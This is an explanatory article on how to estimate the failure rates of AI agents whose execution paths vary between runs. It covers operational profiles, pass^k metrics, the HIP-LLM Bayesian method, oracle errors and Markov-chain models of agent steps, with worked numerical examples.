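# Estimating failure rates of AI agents whose execution paths vary from run to run

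## What a failure rate means when the execution path varies

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model produces an output, the surrounding software carries out any action it specifies (such as a database query, a file edit or a message to a customer), and the model uses the result to produce its next output. Companies use agents to write code, analyse data and answer customers. Agents sometimes fail, and people who rely on them want to know how often.

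Engineers have had methods for estimating the failure rates of conventional software since the early 1970s, known as software reliability engineering. These methods estimate the probability of failure from tests or records of use. They are harder to apply to agents because an agent given the same task twice may take different steps, spend different amounts of money and reach different outcomes. How well the methods work despite this variation is an open question, and most of the confusion about it starts with what the terms mean.

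### One request, run twice

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) puts agents to work as customer-service staff for a fictional shop and a fictional airline. In one shop task, a customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The shop allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so the only correct ending is for the agent to return the bottle and tell her both figures, $54.04 and $41.64.

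Two attempts with the same agent, request and starting database could go differently. In the first, the agent finds the customer's account, opens the order, looks up the cheaper beds and chairs, compares the two savings, asks her to confirm and files the return. In the second, it makes the same look-ups but files the exchange before comparing the savings. That uses up the one change the shop allows, so she can no longer make the return she would have preferred.

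A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the start to a recorded outcome. A *step* is one cycle within a run, in which the model produces output or calls a tool and receives the result. The run's *execution path* is its sequence of steps and states. A *demand* is one request for service with its starting conditions. In this example, the demand is Mei Davis's request together with the shop's records as they stood when she wrote.

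The *oracle* is the procedure that decides whether a run failed. In τ-bench, it is a short program that compares the final database with the correct one and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. This check is fast and objective, but it can err in both directions. It passes a run in which the agent breaks the shop's policy by filing the right return without asking the customer first. In the other direction, Yao and colleagues traced four of the 40 failed runs they read to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. Researchers have since corrected the tasks, and *SEATauBench* (2026), an adaptation to Southeast Asian languages, uses the corrected versions for both the shop and the airline. Failure rates from the 2024 and 2026 tasks therefore estimate slightly different things, even for the same agent.

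Two runs can share almost no steps and both file the correct return, so variation in the path is not itself a failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separately scores whether repeated runs agree in outcome, in the actions taken and in the resources used. A failure rate measures only the outcome, and a different path affects the rate only if it changes how the run ends.

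### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source of variation is sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and software called the decoder then picks a token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy refund dispute with four candidates for the agent's next move: look up the order (probability 0.637), escalate to a human (0.202), ask a clarifying question (0.142) or deny the request (0.019). A decoder that samples according to these probabilities will escalate in about a fifth of runs. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities; at half the temperature, the probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one. A different token can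 therefore lead to a different tool call and a different result, after which the two runs work from different information.

Commercial services do not reliably return identical outputs for the same prompt at temperature zero, even though the decoder always takes the most probable token and makes no random draw. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the order of the additions depends on the size of the batch. Server load can therefore change the last digits of a model's scores, which is enough to swap two tokens that are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the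 same effect, in which one prompt can yield different tokens alone and in a batch, even with no randomness in the decoder.

Prefix caching, like batching, can make outputs vary. This common technique reuses stored computations from an earlier request with the same opening. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested requests one at a time to rule out interference from other requests. Outputs still changed with the cache on, but repeated token for token with it off. Engineers can build servers that always add in the same order, but *LLM-42* (2026) found that one such routine ran up to seven times slower than its ordinary counterpart. The paper suggests that such slowdowns may be why people mostly keep deterministic serving for debugging and verification.

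The remaining sources of variation lie outside the model. A tool may time out in one run and answer in the next. Between runs, someone may change a database row, a web page may move, or the agent's memory may gain something new. A seed, the number that makes a random draw repeatable, doesn't control these changes, as Hydari and Iqbal point out. To repeat a run exactly, a tester also has to freeze or replay the tools and the environment.

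Benchmarks with conversations usually have one more source of variation, a customer played by a second language model. Yao and colleagues ran the agent at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, with a deterministic database, so much of the variation came from the customer by design. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) treats the changing inputs and responses on both sides as a central difficulty of the benchmark. A later extension, which *CAST* (2026) uses alongside the original, gives the simulated customers different personas. Failure rates from such tests describe an agent paired with a particular simulator, and real customers may vary in other ways.

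It makes more sense to define a demand as the customer's request and the starting records, and to treat the customer's wording as variation within it. The customer's later messages answer the agent's earlier ones, so nobody can write them all down before the run begins. Another tester might reasonably count the wording as part of the demand. Runs with different wording would then have different inputs, and it would not be strange for their results to differ, so the tester has to state which definition they used.

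### The formula for a deterministic program

Conventional programs branch and loop, and can take an enormous number of paths. A refund program, for example, handles a gift card differently from a credit card. The term "fixed-path software", which people sometimes use to contrast such programs with agents, is therefore wrong. But the input and the program's state together determine the path and the result. National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015) contrasts this with hardware, where a part can fail at a different moment and from a different cause each time someone repeats the test.

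Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives two reasons to speak of a probability of failure (an event in which the user does not get the service) even when the result is already settled. The assessor does not know which inputs trigger a fault (a defect in the program) or which inputs will arrive. Testing reduces the first uncertainty, while addressing the second requires an *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the demands and conditions that a system meets in use.

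With a fixed program, a reset between demands and an accurate oracle, the failure probability is then a weighted sum:

p = Σ P(x) · F(x), summed over all demands x

Here P(x) is the probability of demand x in the operational profile, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 otherwise. Suppose a refund program always fails on orders paid by gift card and handles all others correctly. The same program has a failure probability of 1% in a shop where 1% of refund requests involve gift cards, and 20% in a shop where 20% do.

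For the same reason, a count of faults is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

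### What an agent adds

For an agent, F(x) has no single value. If we reset the shop's database and send Mei Davis's request again, the run can succeed or fail. We were already uncertain about which demands will arrive and which of them cause failures. With an agent, we are also uncertain about whether a given demand will cause a failure on a particular run. We therefore have to replace the 0 or 1 in the formula with a probability between 0 and 1.

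This depends on what an assessor can specify and reset. Hydari and Iqbal express a model's output as a function of its context and the state of the random number generator. If those are fixed, along with the model's weights and the numerical conditions, the model produces the same output again. If an assessor could also record the batch, the cache, every tool result and every customer message, and treat them all as part of the starting state, the agent would be a deterministic program. Someone who uses a model through a commercial service can see little of this state and control even less. Conventional software can also vary between runs, because parallel processes can interfere with one another depending on their timing. Central Connecticut State University's course notes on software reliability list parallelism among the constructs that tend to produce errors. With agents, though, the unrecorded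 part of the state is routinely large enough to determine the outcome.

Fixing the seed is useful for tracking down a fault, but it is a bad way to estimate a failure rate because the test then covers only one of the many paths that customers will encounter.

Benchmarks that repeat each task report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k because a customer-service agent must succeed every time, whereas a programmer with good tests can keep any attempt that works. If c of n runs at a task succeeded, the estimate of pass^k is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k).

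If six of eight runs succeed, the plain success rate is 75%, pass@2 is 27/28, or about 96%, and pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%. *CAST* still uses pass^k in this form, and *SEATauBench* divides pass^3 by the plain success rate to measure consistency. Both pass@k and pass^k are averages that weight every task equally, so they match an operational profile only if customers make every kind of request equally often, which is true of hardly any shop.

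### Per run, per step, per hour

"Failure rate" can refer to at least three quantities. The failure probability per run is the chance that a run on a demand drawn from the operational profile fails, and "failure rate" will mean this unless a unit of time or steps is named. The risk per step is the chance that a run which has not yet failed fails at its next step; statisticians call it the hazard. Failures per hour count failures against operating time. Take two invented agents, each with 1,000 runs at the same mix of tasks, where a failed run takes as long as a successful one:

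| | Steps per run | Minutes per run | Failed runs | Failures per run | Failures per step | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 2 | 50 | 5% | 0.5% | 1.5 |
| Agent B | 40 | 12 | 100 | 10% | 0.25% | 0.5 |

Agent A fails half as many customers as agent B, but its failure rate is twice as high per step and three times as high per hour because it does the job in fewer steps and less time. Moving agent A to a server that runs twice as fast would double its failures per hour to 3, though no customer would be worse off. Converting one rate into another requires knowing how long runs last and assuming where in a run the failures fall. The per-step column gives only an average, and the risk at the third step may be very different from the risk at the thirtieth.

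None of the three units is correct for every purpose. The course notes recommend probability of failure on demand where requests are intermittent and relatively infrequent, and rate of failure occurrence where a system handles many similar requests in a short time. For an agent that settles refund disputes, the natural unit is the dispute. An agent that watches a network all day has no obvious end to a run, so failures per hour may suit it better. Zhao also distinguishes systems that act on demand from those that operate continuously, and warns that their metrics are not interchangeable.

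### What a usable estimate must answer

"The agent fails 5% of the time" leaves almost everything open. Zhao sets out what a reliability claim about a language-model service must specify, and notes that agents require more, since their tools, permissions and surroundings also affect the result. For an agent the questions come to these:

- Which agent version? The model is only part of it. The instructions, decoding settings, tools, permissions, memory and serving arrangements belong to the version too, and a change in any of them can make the old estimate obsolete.
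- Which demands? The answer is an operational profile, including the state of the environment when each run starts. A list of test tasks will not do unless someone has connected it to actual use.
- Which failures? The oracle needs a rule for runs that end in escalation, in abandonment or at a step limit (τ-bench stops a run after 30 actions). It also needs a rule for runs that reach the right answer and do some damage on the way.
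- Over what exposure? One run, the next thousand runs and an hour of operation are different amounts of opportunity to fail.
- With what uncertainty? In Zhao's invented example, a company will accept a billing-support service only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure. The tests give an estimate of 1.8%, which looks fine, but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support acceptance.

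## The case for counting each run as one trial from an operational profile

Reliability engineers faced these questions long before agents existed, and one view is that their simplest method still works. An assessor draws a demand from the operational profile, lets the agent attempt it once, records success or failure, and repeats this with fresh demands. The proportion of failed runs estimates the failure probability per run. The steps the agent took don't enter the calculation.

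### Replacing the 0 or 1 with a probability

For an agent, p(x), the chance that a run on demand x fails, takes the place of the 0 or 1 in the formula for a deterministic program. With P(x) still the probability of demand x, the failure probability per run is

p = Σ P(x) · p(x), summed over all demands x

p(x) accounts for everything that can differ between two runs on the same demand, from the sampled tokens to the customer's next message. If the assessor picks a demand at random according to P and runs the agent once, the run fails with probability p. If the assessor then restores the agent and its environment to their starting conditions and draws another demand independently, that run also fails with probability p, whatever happened in the previous one. Runs repeated this way are Bernoulli trials, so the number of failures in n runs follows the binomial distribution.

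Suppose one agent always fails on 5% of demands and never fails on the rest, while another has a 5% chance of failing on every demand. If each agent makes one run on each of 400 fresh demands, the number of failures has the same distribution for both. With 20 failures, a standard 95% binomial interval runs from about 3.3% to 7.6% in either case, so the assessor doesn't need to know which kind of agent is being tested.

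The interval already allows for variation in the execution path, because the variance of a single outcome splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of p(x) across demands + average of p(x)(1 − p(x))

Both agents have a total variance of 0.0475. All of it comes from differences between demands for the agent that always fails on certain demands, and from differences between runs on the same demand for the other.

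This argument needs no model of the agent's steps and no access to its internals, so it can be used with models rented through a commercial service. It assumes fresh demands from the profile, an unchanged version of the agent, a complete reset between runs and an accurate oracle. Under this argument, running 400 tasks once each is better than running 40 tasks ten times each, because repeated runs of one task are not independent draws from the profile.

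### Building the profile

The formula's accuracy depends on the accuracy of P(x). *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) sets out a systematic way to find it. The assessor identifies, in order, the groups of customers, the kinds of users within them, the modes in which the system runs, the functions that users need in each mode, and the operations that carry out those functions. The assessor then takes the share at each level from usage records or estimates, and multiplies the shares to get the probability of an operation. If private shoppers send 90% of a shop's requests, 30% of their requests concern returns, and 20% of those returns involve gift cards, then gift-card returns by private shoppers make up 5.4% of the profile.

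Musa, who worked on telephone systems at Bell Labs, defines reliability over a specified time or a specified number of "natural units" in course material reproduced by Williams (2014) in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*. For many agents, a run is such a unit. In slides from Musa (1999), a failure is a departure of the system's behaviour from what users need. These definitions don't require a clock or a fixed execution path, and the definition of failure is helpful for agents because they rarely have a complete written specification.

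An agent's profile has to cover more than task types. Zhao says it must also include environmental states, tool availability, permissions and human intervention. For the shop's agent, the profile would need the mix of returns, exchanges and cancellations, and the state of the records when each request arrives. If the agent has a memory, the profile also needs customers' histories. The profile should reflect how customers behave, including how often they give incomplete information or change their minds.

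A test that leaves out a rare condition can underestimate the failure rate. Suppose an agent fails in 4% of runs when its tools work and in 50% of runs when the payment system is down, which happens for 2% of requests. The failure probability per run is 0.98 × 4% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 4.9%. A test in which the payment system never goes down would give an estimate of about 4%, and adding more runs would not correct it.

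Zhao uses two distributions to account for the wording of requests. The profile gives the frequency of each demand at some chosen level of detail, and a second distribution, K, describes how users word that demand. The chance of failure, p(x), is then an average over wordings, weighted by K, and over the agent's own randomness. Zhao calls the corresponding chance of success "local probabilistic robustness". In an experiment that Zhao cites, changing the format of a prompt without changing its meaning moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points. That range doesn't give a failure rate, because it doesn't show how often users choose the bad formats. If the profile already distinguishes the formats, the assessor must not count them again in K.

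### HIP-LLM, step by step

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) turned these ideas into a method called HIP-LLM in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, which *Reliability Engineering & System Safety* published in 2026. The method estimates the chance that a language model will complete a given number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile.

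The assessor first sorts tasks into domains and subdomains, then counts the tasks and successes in each subdomain. The experiments used a coding domain with two subdomains, basic Python and data science, and a reasoning domain with two reading tests, BoolQ and RACE-H. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions at high-school level.

HIP-LLM then uses a Beta distribution to describe what these counts imply about the unknown success probability, which is one minus the failure probability. The distribution's two parameters behave like counts of successes and failures. If the assessor starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats every success probability as equally likely, and sees 18 successes in 20 tasks, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta(19, 3). Its mean is 19/22, or about 86%.

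The next step, partial pooling, lets results in one subdomain inform estimates for others in the same domain. If μ is the domain's typical success probability and ν measures how closely its subdomains cluster around it, the posterior mean for a subdomain with C successes in N tasks is

(C + νμ) / (N + ν)

Suppose μ is 90% and ν is 30. A subdomain with 6 successes in 10 tasks gets an estimate of 82.5%, much closer to the domain's average than to its own 60%. With 600 successes in 1,000 tasks, the estimate is 60.9%. HIP-LLM infers μ and ν from all the results in the domain. It treats separate domains as independent, so failures at coding don't change the estimate for reading.

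Bayesian methods need a prior, a distribution that expresses what the assessor believed before the test. Reasonable assessors may choose different priors, so HIP-LLM repeats the calculation over a set of them and reports the range of results, called an envelope. In the example of 18 successes in 20, letting each starting parameter vary between 1 and 3 gives posterior means from 79% to 87.5%. With 1,800 successes in 2,000, the range shrinks to about a tenth of a percentage point.

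HIP-LLM applies the operational profile last. It weights each subdomain's success probability by its share of use within the domain, and each domain's by its share of all use. It then raises the result to the power N to get the chance of no failure over the next N tasks, and averages this over the remaining uncertainty. With 95 successes in 100 tasks of one kind and a Beta(1, 1) prior, the chance that the next ten all succeed is about 56%.

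The hierarchy seems to matter less than the data and the profile once each subdomain has a few hundred results. One simulation used the correct profile, a true success probability of 58.6% and between 100 and 1,000 tests per subdomain. A plain Beta model without pooling was off by 0.8 percentage points, while HIP-LLM's central estimates were off by 0.4 to 1.2 points, depending on the prior.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agentic workflows from the method because memory and tool use can make the outcome of one task depend on earlier ones. But they allow a task to contain several related prompts, and the steps within a task may depend on one another in any way. An agent would therefore seem to meet the assumption of independence between tasks if the assessor fully restores its memory and environment before every run. The experiments sent each question to the model separately with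 no history, so they provide no direct evidence that the method works for agents.

### The same scores under different profiles

GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H in these experiments. If 80% of a user's questions resemble BoolQ and 20% resemble RACE-H, the expected failure rate is 0.8 × 9.1% + 0.2 × 44.8%, or about 16%. With the proportions reversed, the same model has an expected failure rate of about 38%, and its chance of getting the next ten questions right falls from about 17% to under 1%.

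Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0% on the same tests, so its failure rate depends much less on the mix:

| Share of questions resembling RACE-H | GPT-4o failure rate | Claude Sonnet 4.5 failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 20% | 16.2% | 11.2% |
| 80% | 37.7% | 14.8% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

These mixes are illustrative and were not measured from real use. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. The 55.2% is also doubtful, because the paper's table of scores puts GPT-4o last of four models on RACE-H by a wide margin, while its description of the posterior curves for the same test ranks it second. One of these is presumably a mistake, but the weighted sum works the same way whichever is right.

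### What if the profile is unknown or changes?

If an assessor knows only that RACE-H-like questions make up between 20% and 80% of use, they can claim only that GPT-4o's failure rate is between about 16% and 38%. More test runs would make the two scores more precise but leave this range almost unchanged. To narrow it, the assessor needs to know more precisely what share of use these questions make up.

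An error in the profile matters more when the system's failure rate varies more between kinds of demand. Moving 10% of use from BoolQ to RACE-H raises GPT-4o's failure rate by 3.6 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.6. If a system failed equally often on every kind of demand, an error in the profile would not affect the estimate. This may explain some of the disagreement among the older experiments reviewed in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty* (Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo, 2020). Musa found that the error in the reliability estimate was usually less than a fifth of the error in the profile, while another group found that the estimation error grew in proportion to the profile error.

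Pietrantuono and colleagues give an example in which 4,000 test requests of five types produce five failures. Under one profile, the expected failure probability is 0.26%. Swapping the shares of the least reliable type and a much more reliable one raises it to 0.52%, even though the test results are the same.

Their remedy is to keep learning the profile after release. They represent uncertainty about the shares with a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two categories, and update it by counting requests of each type. Because old counts become misleading when use changes, they run several versions of the estimate side by side, each with a different length of history, and use the one that best fits the latest requests.

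They tried this on five web services that process text. They first tested each request type equally often, then simulated two changes in the mix. After the smaller change, estimates based on the original tests were off by an average of 4.8 percentage points. Updating with the full history reduced the error to 2.9 points, and choosing how much history to use reduced it to 0.5. After the larger change, the corresponding errors were 8.4, 5.4 and 1.9 points. They ran each scenario only once, so these averages are rough, but the direction is what one would expect.

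This problem is harder with agents because users adapt to them. People who find that an agent handles simple refunds well may start giving it complicated disputes. Pietrantuono and colleagues assume that only the shares of the types change and the mix of requests within each type stays the same. If refund requests become harder but no more frequent, the counts by type will look normal. The assessor would notice only when failures increased, and only if someone was still checking outcomes.

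Benchmarks also fail to reproduce anyone's pattern of use, because their designers often choose difficult tasks to expose faults or separate strong models from weak ones. An assessor can correct for this by weighting each result by that kind of task's share of actual use divided by its share of the benchmark. Suppose half of a test set consists of gift-card orders, and an agent fails on 40% of them and 2% of the rest. The raw failure rate is 21%, but in a shop where gift cards account for 1% of requests, the weighted rate is 2.4%. Zhao points out that weighting cannot make up for demands that the test left out altogether. If no task in a benchmark includes a broken tool, for example, an assessor cannot learn from the results how the agent copes with one.

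### Three models reading chemical hazard pages

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied HIP-LLM to part of an agent system. The system finds a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, turns the page into images, and has a model list the hazard statements, which are standard codes for dangers such as flammability. The researchers held the first two stages constant by saving the pages in advance, and tested the last stage. A run succeeded only if the list matched the agency's record exactly.

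They chose nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol, and submitted each one ten times to three models. They excluded three calls to Gemini-2.5-Flash that returned server errors. In the majority vote, the system kept each hazard code that most of the available models had reported:

| Configuration | Failed runs | Runs counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 90 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 | 87 |
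| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 | 90 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 90 |

The vote corrected nearly all the errors of the two weaker models, but it did no better than GPT-5-mini alone. It failed once, when a server error removed Gemini's answer. The two remaining models both had to report a code for the vote to keep it, and one of them missed a code.

Combining answers adds another component that can fail. If the vote itself fails with probability v, and Φ is the chance that at least two of the three models fail, the system fails with probability

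v + (1 − v) · Φ

Adding models cannot bring the system's failure probability below v, the probability that the vote itself fails. Tunctürk and colleagues estimated the system's failure probability from the results of the individual models. With v at 0.1%, the envelope was 3.6% to 6.2%. With v at 5%, it was 8.3% to 10.8%, compared with 8.2% to 12.6% for Gemini alone. A vote that fails once in twenty demands would therefore remove most of the system's advantage over Gemini, the middle model, and GPT-5-mini alone, at 0.05% to 3.6%, would be the better choice.

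The study usefully demonstrates how to use evidence about individual models to assess a whole system, but it is weak evidence about the models themselves. Running nine hand-picked substances ten times each does not produce 90 independent demands. All 30 of Qwen's failures came from three substances that it got wrong on every attempt, and all of Gemini's came from one. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, the envelopes for the vote and for GPT-5-mini overlapped, so they could no longer tell which was better.

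The researchers also assumed the profile, in which 20% of demands involve substances with one hazard statement and 80% involve substances with several. A company couldn't sort its incoming requests this way, because the number of statements is part of the answer the system is supposed to find. The company would need a proxy that is visible beforehand, such as the size of the molecule.

### When the oracle makes mistakes

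The hazard study had an official record to check against. Most agents do work that is harder to judge, and an inaccurate oracle distorts the estimate in a predictable way. Let s be the share of real failures that the oracle catches and f the share of good runs that it wrongly marks as failures. The observed failure rate is then

q = s · p + f · (1 − p)

If the true failure rate is 5%, and the oracle detects 90% of failures (s) but wrongly marks 3% of good runs as failures (f), the observed rate (q) is about 7.4%. An assessor who knows s and f can recover the true rate as (q − f)/(s − f). The correction works poorly when failures are rare. At a true rate of 0.1%, the observed rate with the same oracle is about 3.1%, nearly all of it false alarms, and a small error in f could exceed the true rate.

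Experts have to review a sample of runs to find s and f. Zhao warns that agreement between automated judges isn't enough, because they may share a bias. Language models used as judges can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position or answers resembling their own. The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Tunctürk and colleagues excluded Gemini's three lost calls as infrastructure errors, which gives a rate of 8.0%. But a user who needed the hazard codes would have got nothing from those calls, and counting them as failures raises the rate to 11.1%.

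### Familiar concepts, harder modelling

Zhao's position is that none of these difficulties calls for a new meaning of reliability. The question is still how likely the system is to do what its users need under stated conditions, but it has become much harder to justify the assumptions behind an answer. Zhao sets out ten modelling considerations and follows them through five cases: a coin toss, safety-critical software, an image classifier, a self-driving car and a language-model service. The two ends of that comparison look like this:

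| Consideration | Coin toss | Language-model service |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Chance of heads | Failure probability or expected severity per task, or events per hour |
| Unit | One toss | One bounded task, possibly with several turns |
| Failure and severity | Tails when heads is required | Anything from an unresolved task to a loss of privacy |
| Oracle | Looking at the coin | Rules, people or models, which may disagree or share a bias |
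| Random process | Bernoulli trials | Depends on the outcome measured, and may involve hidden states |
| Dependence | None if each toss starts afresh | Shared users, context, memory and servers may link outcomes |
| Operational profile | The way the coin is tossed | A changing mix of users, requests, languages and histories |
| Variation within a demand | Normally none | Wording, format and order of the context |
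| Estimate and uncertainty | A binomial interval | Must also allow for the profile, the oracle, dependence and rare events |
| Lifetime of the claim | As long as the coin stays the same | Until a relevant change in the service, its users or the oracle |

Some of these, such as the claim and the unit, are mainly matters of definition that an assessor can settle before testing starts. The profile, the oracle and dependence are more troublesome because extra runs don't fix problems with them. If the profile is wrong, for example, ten thousand runs give a very precise estimate of the failure rate under a different pattern of use.

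Zhao's comparison covers only language-model services. The proposed framework has not been tested as a whole, and Zhao leaves a full version for agents to later research. For agents, the unit of assessment would be a run, which fits the binomial method well. But the oracle would have to examine the agent's intermediate steps as well as its final answer.

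## The case for modelling the steps inside a run

When an assessor counts runs as trials, a forty-step run yields one data point, a pass or a fail. Supporters of modelling the steps think this throws away most of the evidence. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Le et al., 2026) gives the example of a finance company whose refund agent succeeds in 72% of tasks on τ-bench. The company wants to know how often the agent would succeed with a larger step budget and how much a fallback search tool would help, but it can't work out either from the 72%.

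The alternative is to describe a run as a series of moves between a few states, such as planning and calling a tool, and to estimate the probability of each move. Engineers have modelled conventional programs this way since the late 1970s.

### Program modules and usage chains

Cheung (1980), in *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model*, treated a program as a set of modules that pass control to one another. The model is a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. Its inputs are the reliability of each module and the probability that control passes from one module to another. These transition probabilities depend on what users ask for.

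Suppose a refund program looks up an order with a module that works 99.9% of the time. It then passes control either to a card module that is 99.9% reliable or to a gift-card module that is 95% reliable. If 10% of orders involve gift cards, the program's reliability is

0.999 × (0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 99.3%

If half of them do, it is 97.4%. Cheung also developed a sensitivity analysis to find the modules whose reliability most affects that of the whole system. Raising the gift-card module's reliability to 97% would add 0.2 percentage points to the system's reliability in the shop with few gift cards and 1 point in the shop with many.

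Whittaker and Thomason (1994), in *A Markov Chain Model for Statistical Software Testing*, described what users do with Markov chains, which they called usage chains. Testers at the time usually drew inputs from a single distribution, but the probability of an input can change as the software runs. In their example, a menu program lets the user enter, analyse or print data only after selecting a project, so the chain's state has to record both the cursor's position and whether the user has selected a project. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) presents usage chains as a way to represent every possible scenario of use with its proper frequency.

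To produce a test, a tester walks through the usage chain from start to finish, picking each input at random according to its probability. In the menu example, a test has 20.1 inputs on average, with a standard deviation of 15.8. The results go into a second chain, the testing chain. Each test adds to the counts on the transitions it used, and each failure adds a new state at the point where it occurred. From this chain, Whittaker and Thomason calculated the probability of getting from start to finish without a failure and the average number of steps between failures. They recommended stopping when the testing chain had become statistically close to the usage chain and stayed there. A failure increases the difference between the two chains, and only more tests without failures reduce it again.

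They preferred this to a plain list of results because tests differ in length and probability, and so contribute different amounts of information. But the transition probabilities in their usage chain describe the user, and the testers chose those probabilities and generated the tests from them. With an agent, much of the randomness comes from the agent's choices, so the assessor has to estimate the probabilities from recorded runs.

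### An agent as an absorbing chain

An absorbing Markov chain has two kinds of state. A run moves among the transient states until it enters an absorbing state, where it stays. For an agent, the absorbing states are success and failure. Let Q be the table of probabilities of moving from one transient state to another, and let R list the probability of going directly from each transient state to success. Then

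N = (I − Q)^−1

gives the expected number of visits to each transient state before the run ends, where I is the identity matrix. The formula works because N equals I + Q + Q² + …, which adds up the chances of being in each state after no steps, one step, two steps and so on. Two more formulas follow:

eventual success = N R

success within d steps = (I − Q^d) N R

Each gives one probability for every possible starting state, and the assessor reads off the entry for the state in which runs begin.

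Take an invented agent with two transient states, "plan" and "act", that always starts in "plan":

| From | To "plan" | To "act" | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Plan" | 0 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| "Act" | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The chance of going from "plan" to "act" and back is 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.855. The expected number of visits to "plan" is therefore 1/(1 − 0.855), or 6.90. The agent goes on to "act" after 90% of those visits, so it visits "act" 6.21 times on average, and the mean length of a run is 13.1 steps. Since 8% of visits to "plan" end in success, a run succeeds with probability 6.90 × 0.08, or 0.552. The other 44.8% of runs fail, 13.8% in "plan" and 31.0% in "act".

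If an engineer halves the failure chance of "act" to 0.025, so that the agent returns to "plan" with probability 0.975, eventual success rises to 0.653. The mean length also rises, to 15.5 steps, because runs that would have failed carry on. Failures in "act" fall only to 18.4% of runs, since the agent now visits that state more often. For the same reason, failures in "plan" rise to 16.3%, although "plan" itself is unchanged. Halving the failure chance of "plan" instead, and sending those runs on to "act", would raise eventual success only to 0.590.

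The chain also gives the success rate under a step limit:

| Step limit | Original agent | Agent with the improved "act" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.0% | 31.3% |
| 20 | 43.7% | 47.6% |
| 30 | 49.9% | 56.1% |
| None | 55.2% | 65.3% |

A test with a limit of ten steps would make the improvement look almost worthless, because most of the runs it prevents from failing would have failed later or still need several more steps to succeed.

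Le and colleagues also give a shortcut for estimating the effect of a small change to one transition without recalculating the whole chain. For the improved "act", it predicts a gain of 8.6 percentage points, compared with the exact gain of 10.1. They recommend using the shortcut to decide which changes are worth a new benchmark run.

### When the steps improve the estimate

The chain may add nothing if the only question is how often the agent fails under the tested conditions. Suppose 1,000 complete runs visit "plan" 6,900 times, and 552 of those visits end in success. The chain estimates 6.9 visits per run and a success chance of 552/6,900 per visit. Their product, 552/1,000, is the proportion of runs that succeeded.

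The chain returns the observed success rate whenever all runs start in the same state and finish, and the assessor estimates each transition by its observed frequency. This holds for any choice of states, even if the agent's behaviour isn't Markovian. The binomial method gives the same estimate, so the sampling error is also the same, however many steps the assessor recorded.

The case for modelling the steps is stronger when the assessor has separate evidence about some transitions. For example, a company might know from its payment logs that an upgrade has cut the failure chance of "act" from 5% to 3%. Putting the new value into the chain gives an eventual success rate of 63.0% without any new runs. The assessor can also use the chain to answer questions about conditions the runs didn't cover, such as a longer step limit. But these answers depend on the Markov assumption, and the agreement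 between the chain and the observed success rate doesn't support that assumption.

### From logs to a chain

An agent's log contains text, tool calls and error messages, which have to be turned into states. Le and colleagues developed a procedure called TraceToChain that does this automatically.

TraceToChain describes each step by a list of numbers. These can record simple facts, such as the type of tool, whether the step is a retry and any error code, or they can come from a model that converts text into numbers. TraceToChain then groups similar steps using a clustering method called Ward linkage, and each group becomes a state. It chooses the number of states using the silhouette score, which compares how close steps are to others in their own group with how close they are to steps in neighbouring groups.

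The next task is to estimate the transitions. With m transient states, the estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is

(number of moves from i to j + 1) / (number of exits from i + m + 2)

The added 1 is called Laplace smoothing. It prevents the chain from assigning zero probability to a transition that hasn't been observed yet. The same rule applies to exits to success and failure, so the denominator contains m + 2.

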